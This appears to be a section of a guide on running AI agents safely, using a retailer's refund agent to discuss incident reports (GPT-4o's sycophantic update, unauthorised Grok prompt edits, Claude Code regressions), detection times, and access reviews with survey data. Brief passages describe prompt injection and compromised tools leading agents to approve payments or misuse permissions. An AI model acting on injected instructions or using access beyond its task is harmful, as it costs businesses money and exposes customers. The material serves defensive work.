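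OpenAI changed its release process. Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, can now block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. It promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the withdrawn update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Announcements also help with detection, because users who know the date of a change can connect it to what they see.

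### Two edits to Grok's prompt

The two Grok cases are closer to security failures, because in each one someone changed a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, quotes the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI let users read the prompt, and several noticed the line. Babuschkin said that xAI "immediately reverted it" and that "the system is working as it should".

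Publishing the prompt helped people find the edit, but nothing had stopped one employee from changing what Grok told everyone. Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again changed a Grok prompt, this one for the account that answers questions on X. The account began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software.

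The next day, xAI said in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces that the edit was unauthorised and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the edit or explain how they got around the review. A reply that Grok generated for a user attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

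xAI announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

Only the additional checks could prevent another such edit, and xAI did not describe them. Public prompts can help people find a bad edit afterwards, as they did in February, but only if Grok loads the published text. An employee who can bypass review might also be able to change the running prompt without changing the GitHub copy. The retailer's client detects this kind of change by checking the prompt it loads against the release manifest, which works only if the people who edit prompts cannot edit the manifest on their own.

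An outsider who had stolen that employee's password could presumably have made the same edits. An attacker did something similar to Amazon Q Developer, using an access key to add code. The Grok edits were conspicuous, and a subtler change, such as a line that made the agent recommend a particular seller, could have lasted much longer.

### Times to detection and reversal

| Change | What revealed it | Time to detection | Release to reversal |
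|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | User complaints | Complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code: caching bug | User complaints | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limits | Ablation on a broader set of tests | Four days at most | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update | User feedback and internal monitoring | About 3 days | About 5 days; prompt patch after 3 |
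| Grok, February 2025 | Users who read the prompt | Not published | Not published; "immediately" once users pointed it out |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users who saw strange replies | About a day at most | Not published |

These times can't be used to rank the companies, because detection means something different in almost every row, but they do show where the time went. Anthropic heard about the lower reasoning effort early and spent most of the 34 days trying other remedies. Much of the delay with the caching bug came from finding the cause. OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem and about two more to start and finish the rollback. Faster rollback tools would have helped OpenAI somewhat but would hardly have helped Anthropic.

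Users helped reveal every one of these faults. Even the ablation that exposed the length limits was part of an investigation prompted by complaints. But many security faults give users no reason to complain. Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent pay an undeserved $50 in one session out of 2,000. At 100,000 sessions a day, that costs $2,500 daily, or $10,000 in four days and $85,000 in 34. The retailer should continue the canary's nightly payment checks after full release, at least on a sample.

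### Later cases at OpenAI

Like Anthropic's report, more recent ones describe several small faults at once. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent was gradually getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged, rather than a single large cause.

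In September 2026 Codex users complained about the quality of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), OpenAI found three faults. Some skills written for earlier models ran too often or kept the new model from checking its own work. An optional experiment in managing conversation context could make the agent stop early or answer old messages, and it affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users before OpenAI switched it off. Some of the engines serving the model were misconfigured, which measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled.

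A customer would have difficulty finding the misconfigured engines. The retailer's manifest could show the same model, prompt and tools for every session while some sessions received worse answers from the provider's machines. Comparing sessions might reveal a difference, but only the provider could explain it.

The problem with old skills is easier to prevent. Skills are part of the release, so a team that changes the model has to retest them even if nobody has edited them. ChatGPT's habit of avoiding users' names seems to have had a similar cause. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI began correcting the habit in December, after admitting that it had gone too far in telling an earlier model to use names less often.

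### Missing evidence

Each company wrote its own account and had a reason to present its failure as understood and fixed. Outsiders could see Grok's replies and the dates of Claude Code's releases, but they cannot check which internal tests ran or what the testers said. Anthropic does not say how many people its three changes affected, and neither does OpenAI for the GPT-4o update or xAI for the Grok edits.

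A more serious gap is that developers don't publish reports on the changes they catch before release, so nobody can calculate from the public record how well a review works. The caching bug passed every check that Anthropic lists, but those same checks may have stopped hundreds of other bugs.

*Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report from Anthropic, describes a two-week effort to speed up the company's website and mentions no rollbacks. If every fault had been rolled back quickly, no rollbacks in 3,000 independent changes would put the upper bound on the fault rate at about one in 1,000. But two of the three Claude Code faults lasted longer than two weeks, so a count taken at the end of such an effort could miss faults that were already live. Changes made for speed may also carry different risks from changes to a prompt.

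The retailer can collect the missing figures for its own agent. It should log every proposed change to a prompt, model or tool, including those that a reviewer or test stopped, and record which check stopped each one. For changes it later withdraws, it should add the dates of release, first warning, confirmed cause and reversal. After a year, the team could see from the log which checks catch faults and whether it loses more time noticing a problem, finding its cause or deciding what to do.

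## Guidance and surveys: access review and how far practice follows advice

Access review, the last of the six stages, is necessary because permissions accumulate. Design review determines the initial permissions, but people later add more to solve urgent problems, and nobody has a reason to remove the added permissions.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies wrote together, illustrates the danger with an invented procurement agent. The agent's owners checked its broad permissions only when they first deployed it. An attacker who later compromised a minor tool in its workflow could change contracts and approve payments. The logs looked normal because a trusted agent had taken every action.

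### The steps of a review

1. List everything that gives an agent access. Each agent needs a named owner, and the list should include its accounts, tokens, connected servers and the OAuth grants that people have approved for it. The reviewer should get these from the systems that issue access, such as the payment provider's list of keys, because teams forget agents they no longer use. A token that matches no agent in the company's register needs an explanation the same day.
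2. Compare the permissions granted with the permissions used. The logs show which ones the agent has used since the last review.
3. Remove or narrow what the agent doesn't need. The release that the team would roll back to must also work with the reduced permissions, so the team tests it before making the change final.
4. Rotate the secrets that remain. The team issues a new secret, switches the client to it, revokes the old one and confirms that the provider now rejects it.
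5. Retire abandoned agents. Stopping the program is not enough, because its tokens still work for anyone who has a copy. The team revokes those first, then deletes the accounts, scheduled jobs and stored memory.
6. Record the decision: what the reviewer kept, why, and when the next review is due.

The more often an agent runs without using a permission, the stronger the evidence that the permission is unnecessary. The refund agent handles about 18 million sessions in six months. If it never used a permission in that time, the upper-bound formula given earlier implies that it needs the permission in at most about one session in six million. An agent that ran only 200 times without using the permission could still need it in up to 1.5% of its runs. Both figures assume that the next six months will resemble the last, so a review in June could miss a permission that the agent needs only for Christmas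 returns.

An injected instruction or a badly worded prompt could lead an agent to use a permission it does not need, so the reviewer also has to compare the use with the agent's purpose.

### The refund agent after six months

The retailer's first review might produce this table.

| Access | Granted | Used in six months | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read every order since the shop opened | No order older than 14 months | Limit to 18 months; staff handle older orders |
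| Payment tokens | Issue refunds of any size | No refund above $200 | Set a $200 limit at the payment provider |
| Email token | Send messages and edit templates | Edited templates only during a redesign in the second month | Remove editing |
| Ticket connector | Read and write tickets through an engineer's own account | Daily, but the engineer has changed teams | Create an account that belongs to the agent |
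| Shadow-run account | Read orders | Nothing since the last release | Delete; create a new one for the next shadow run |
| Pilot agent for exchanges | Read orders and create shipments | Nothing for four months | Revoke its tokens and delete its account |

The change to the payment tokens matters most. The refund handler already sends requests above $200 to staff, but someone who stole a token could avoid the handler by contacting the payment provider directly, where only a limit set at the provider would apply. The email token is a typical case of leftover access. The designers needed template editing for two weeks, but the agent kept that permission for another four months. An intruder with the token could have put a malicious link in every email the shop sends.

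The six-month interval is a judgement, and agents that can do more damage should be reviewed more often. In a framework for its bank examiners, the US regulator OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. It says a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The comparison also applies to the retailer, though it is not a bank, because its agent pays refunds.

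Some events should start a review early:

- The agent's owner leaves or changes jobs.
- The team adds a tool, connects a server or changes the model.
- A supplier reports a breach, or someone finds a secret in a log.
- The agent uses a permission for the first time in months, or another system repeatedly refuses its requests.
- A pilot ends or loses its funding.

### Shared accounts, borrowed authority and combined permissions

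Companies designed access reviews for employees, who usually have one account and one manager each, but many agents have neither their own account nor a manager. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 43% of respondents said their agents used shared or generic service accounts. If four agents share an account, it needs the permissions of all four, so each agent has more access than it needs. The logs record the account but not which agent used it, and revoking the account's access to stop one agent also stops the other three.

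In the same survey, 31% of respondents said that agents operated under a human user's identity. A review of that user's account may not reveal that an agent has more access than it needs, because the user may need that access. For example, an accountant needs the payroll system, but an agent that formats the accountant's slides does not. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, adds that agents running under a user's account can impersonate the user, which makes it hard to establish later who did what.

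A requester's identity is useful for limiting what an agent can do, as in the refund handler's ownership check. Giving the agent all of a person's permissions is dangerous.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination, as in the lethal trifecta, and a reviewer who approves them one at a time will miss this. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Applying Meta's Rule of Two to the whole list is quicker.

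An agent might gather facts from several systems that are each fairly harmless but together reveal something sensitive. The usual permissions apply to each source separately, so they do not settle whether the user may see the combined answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves this as an open question.

### Standing permissions and short-lived credentials

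A standing permission remains valid until someone withdraws it. Agents often hold one as an API key or bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The alternative is to issue a credential for each task. Before each refund, the client asks a separate service for permission. The service checks the request and issues a token that allows a refund of up to $45 on one order and expires after five minutes. If a company replaces a standing key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With the five-minute token, the average is two and a half minutes. Some systems also tie a token to a private key that the client holds, so a thief can't use a copy of the token without that key.

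A token's scope matters as well as its lifetime. Amazon's build token, for example, had broader permissions than it needed. The refund agent's payment tokens are already short-lived, so the retailer could improve them next by restricting each one to a single order.

Short-lived credentials do not stop an intruder who controls the client, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. An injected ticket can also lead to a request that looks legitimate, and the service will then issue a valid token for it. The rules that decide which tokens an agent may request are standing permissions. If the service grants every refund the agent asks for, the expiry time adds little protection, so the access review has to include these rules.

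They also take work to set up, and refunds stop if the issuing service fails. In Baron's survey, 27% of respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering, and another 32% did not know. Baron suggests that the setup effort may lead teams to rely on shared accounts and long-lived keys.

### What official bodies ask for

CISA and the US National Security Agency published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). Its advice is not legally binding.

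The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. High-impact actions should require credentials issued at the time of use, and an agent should never be able to change its own privileges. Companies should keep a register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent or key.

For third-party components, the agencies recommend a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. They advise companies to deploy agents in phases, increasing access and autonomy at each phase and reducing both after failures. They also recommend keeping earlier versions for rollback, classifying actions partly by how reversible they are, and requiring human approval before high-impact actions.

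In another of their invented cases, which closely resembles the refund agent, a support agent checks permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored results. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the old approvals to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's handler avoids part of this problem because it checks the customer and order on every call.

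The strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the refund agent, which handles home addresses and pays out money. The customer data is sensitive even though the retailer could argue that a $200 limit and a daily ceiling make the payments low-risk. Many companies already allow agents to do more than this recommendation would. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of surveyed IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

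NIST has less finished guidance on agents. Its SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but both are still proposals. The only overlay with a published outline is for predictive AI, such as credit scoring. According to Digital Health Insights, the single-agent overlay would cover systems such as workplace assistants and coding agents. The overlay project also draws on SP 800-218A, the generative AI supplement described in the background section.

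NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when it replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a US executive order.

The February 2026 draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists largely of questions, including how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The paper suggests building on existing standards, including OAuth, and concentrates on agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outsiders for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NCCoE summarizes the comments on the project's current page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples but has not published it.

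All this advice rests mainly on expert judgement. Some of it draws on long experience. For example, NIST writes that stolen long-lived tokens have caused many serious incidents over the years. Other recommendations, such as the six agencies' proposal to give agents reputation scores, are much less certain. The agencies call for "regular" audits without setting an interval, and they don't compare organisations that followed the advice with ones that didn't.

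### How many organisations follow the advice

Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell a remedy. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a survey by Syskit, which sells governance software. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises one by the accounting and consulting firm EY.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What it asked | Answer |
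|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | Aembit, which sells access management for agents | 228 IT and security professionals | How often they rotate agents' credentials | 33% unsure; 9% rarely or never |
| Poireault | Syskit | 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 staff | Whether they completed a thorough permission review before deploying AI tools | 43% yes |
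| Zorz | Probably the security vendor Illumio, whose executive comments on the results | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Whether they can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% yes |
| Neely | EY, which sells assurance services | 202 executives at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Whether they can detect unauthorised agents | 26% no |

Estimates of how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents vary with the wording of the question. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* describes a survey by the research firm EMA for the security vendor Cequence, in which 53% had an automated, central inventory, 18% kept a manual one and 28% could see only some of their agents. EMA concluded that 47% could not reliably list their agents, but this figure includes everyone with a manual list, which may be adequate for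 a company with three agents. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% kept a real-time register and 32% had records that were not updated in real time.

SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that about 14% of organisations in the EMA survey let agents connect to any MCP server. Most of the others had a list of approved servers, but only 49% of those had a team that regularly maintained and audited it. The rest may still check their lists occasionally.

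Ownership is often unclear too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by Zenity, only 15% of respondents could name an owner for more than three-quarters of their agents.

Surveys have also asked whether organisations could shut an agent down. In Baron's survey, 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, 35% were moderately confident, and 7% said they had no clear way to do it. Okta, which sells identity software, reports in *Global CISO Insights 2026* that 26% can revoke access within minutes. A timed rehearsal, like the one recommended for rollback, would be better evidence than respondents' confidence.

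Retiring agents seems to be one of the weakest practices. The Paypers reports that 21% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, had a formal process for it. In the EMA survey, companies had paused or dropped 30% of their agent pilots, so there are probably many leftover credentials.

Several surveys show a gap between confidence and practice. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents were running, according to Claw Times, but 82% had unknown agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Poireault reports that 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour. The second comparison is weaker evidence of a gap, because a company could know who has access and still need a day to document it.

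Headlines can exaggerate survey results. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) announces Baron's survey, and its headline figure, 68%, includes everyone who did not choose the top answer, "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them. Aembit helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 18% said their organisation used no agents, and if they answered the question about rotating credentials, they could account for much of the 33% who were unsure.

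With 228 respondents, chance can move a result by about six percentage points in either direction, and nobody checked the answers against the companies' systems. The surveys are good enough to show that many organisations lack a complete list of agents or a way to retire them, but not whether the true share is 30% or 60%.

### When reviews become routine approval

The main objection to access reviews is that people approve everything. A manager with 200 permissions to confirm by Friday has little reason to remove any, because removing one the agent needs causes a fault everyone notices, while keeping an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment faced a similar choice. Zorz quotes Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, who says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better,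 "but that day rarely comes".

Usage data shortens the list. If the logs show that an agent recently used 170 of the 200 permissions for their registered purpose, the manager only has to decide on the other 30. The reviewer should still examine a sample of the 170, because a permission can be used daily and still be much too broad, as the refund agent's payment tokens were.

With automatic expiry, an agent loses a permission unless someone renews it. The retailer could give every temporary permission an end date, such as two weeks for the template redesign, and require a written reason to extend it. Losing a permission can cause an outage, so the owner needs a warning in advance and staff need a quick way to restore access. Owners can also start renewing permissions out of habit, especially if it takes one click.

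EY's survey offers some evidence that reviews can do more than confirm decisions already made. Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. But EY sells such reviews, and a detailed examination before launch differs from repeated routine checks of an agent that seems to work.

The retailer can test its reviews by adding an unnecessary permission to a test agent and seeing whether the reviewer removes it. It should also count the permissions the reviewer removes in each review. If the reviewer removes none in a year and also misses the planted one, the retailer should shorten the list or let more permissions expire automatically.
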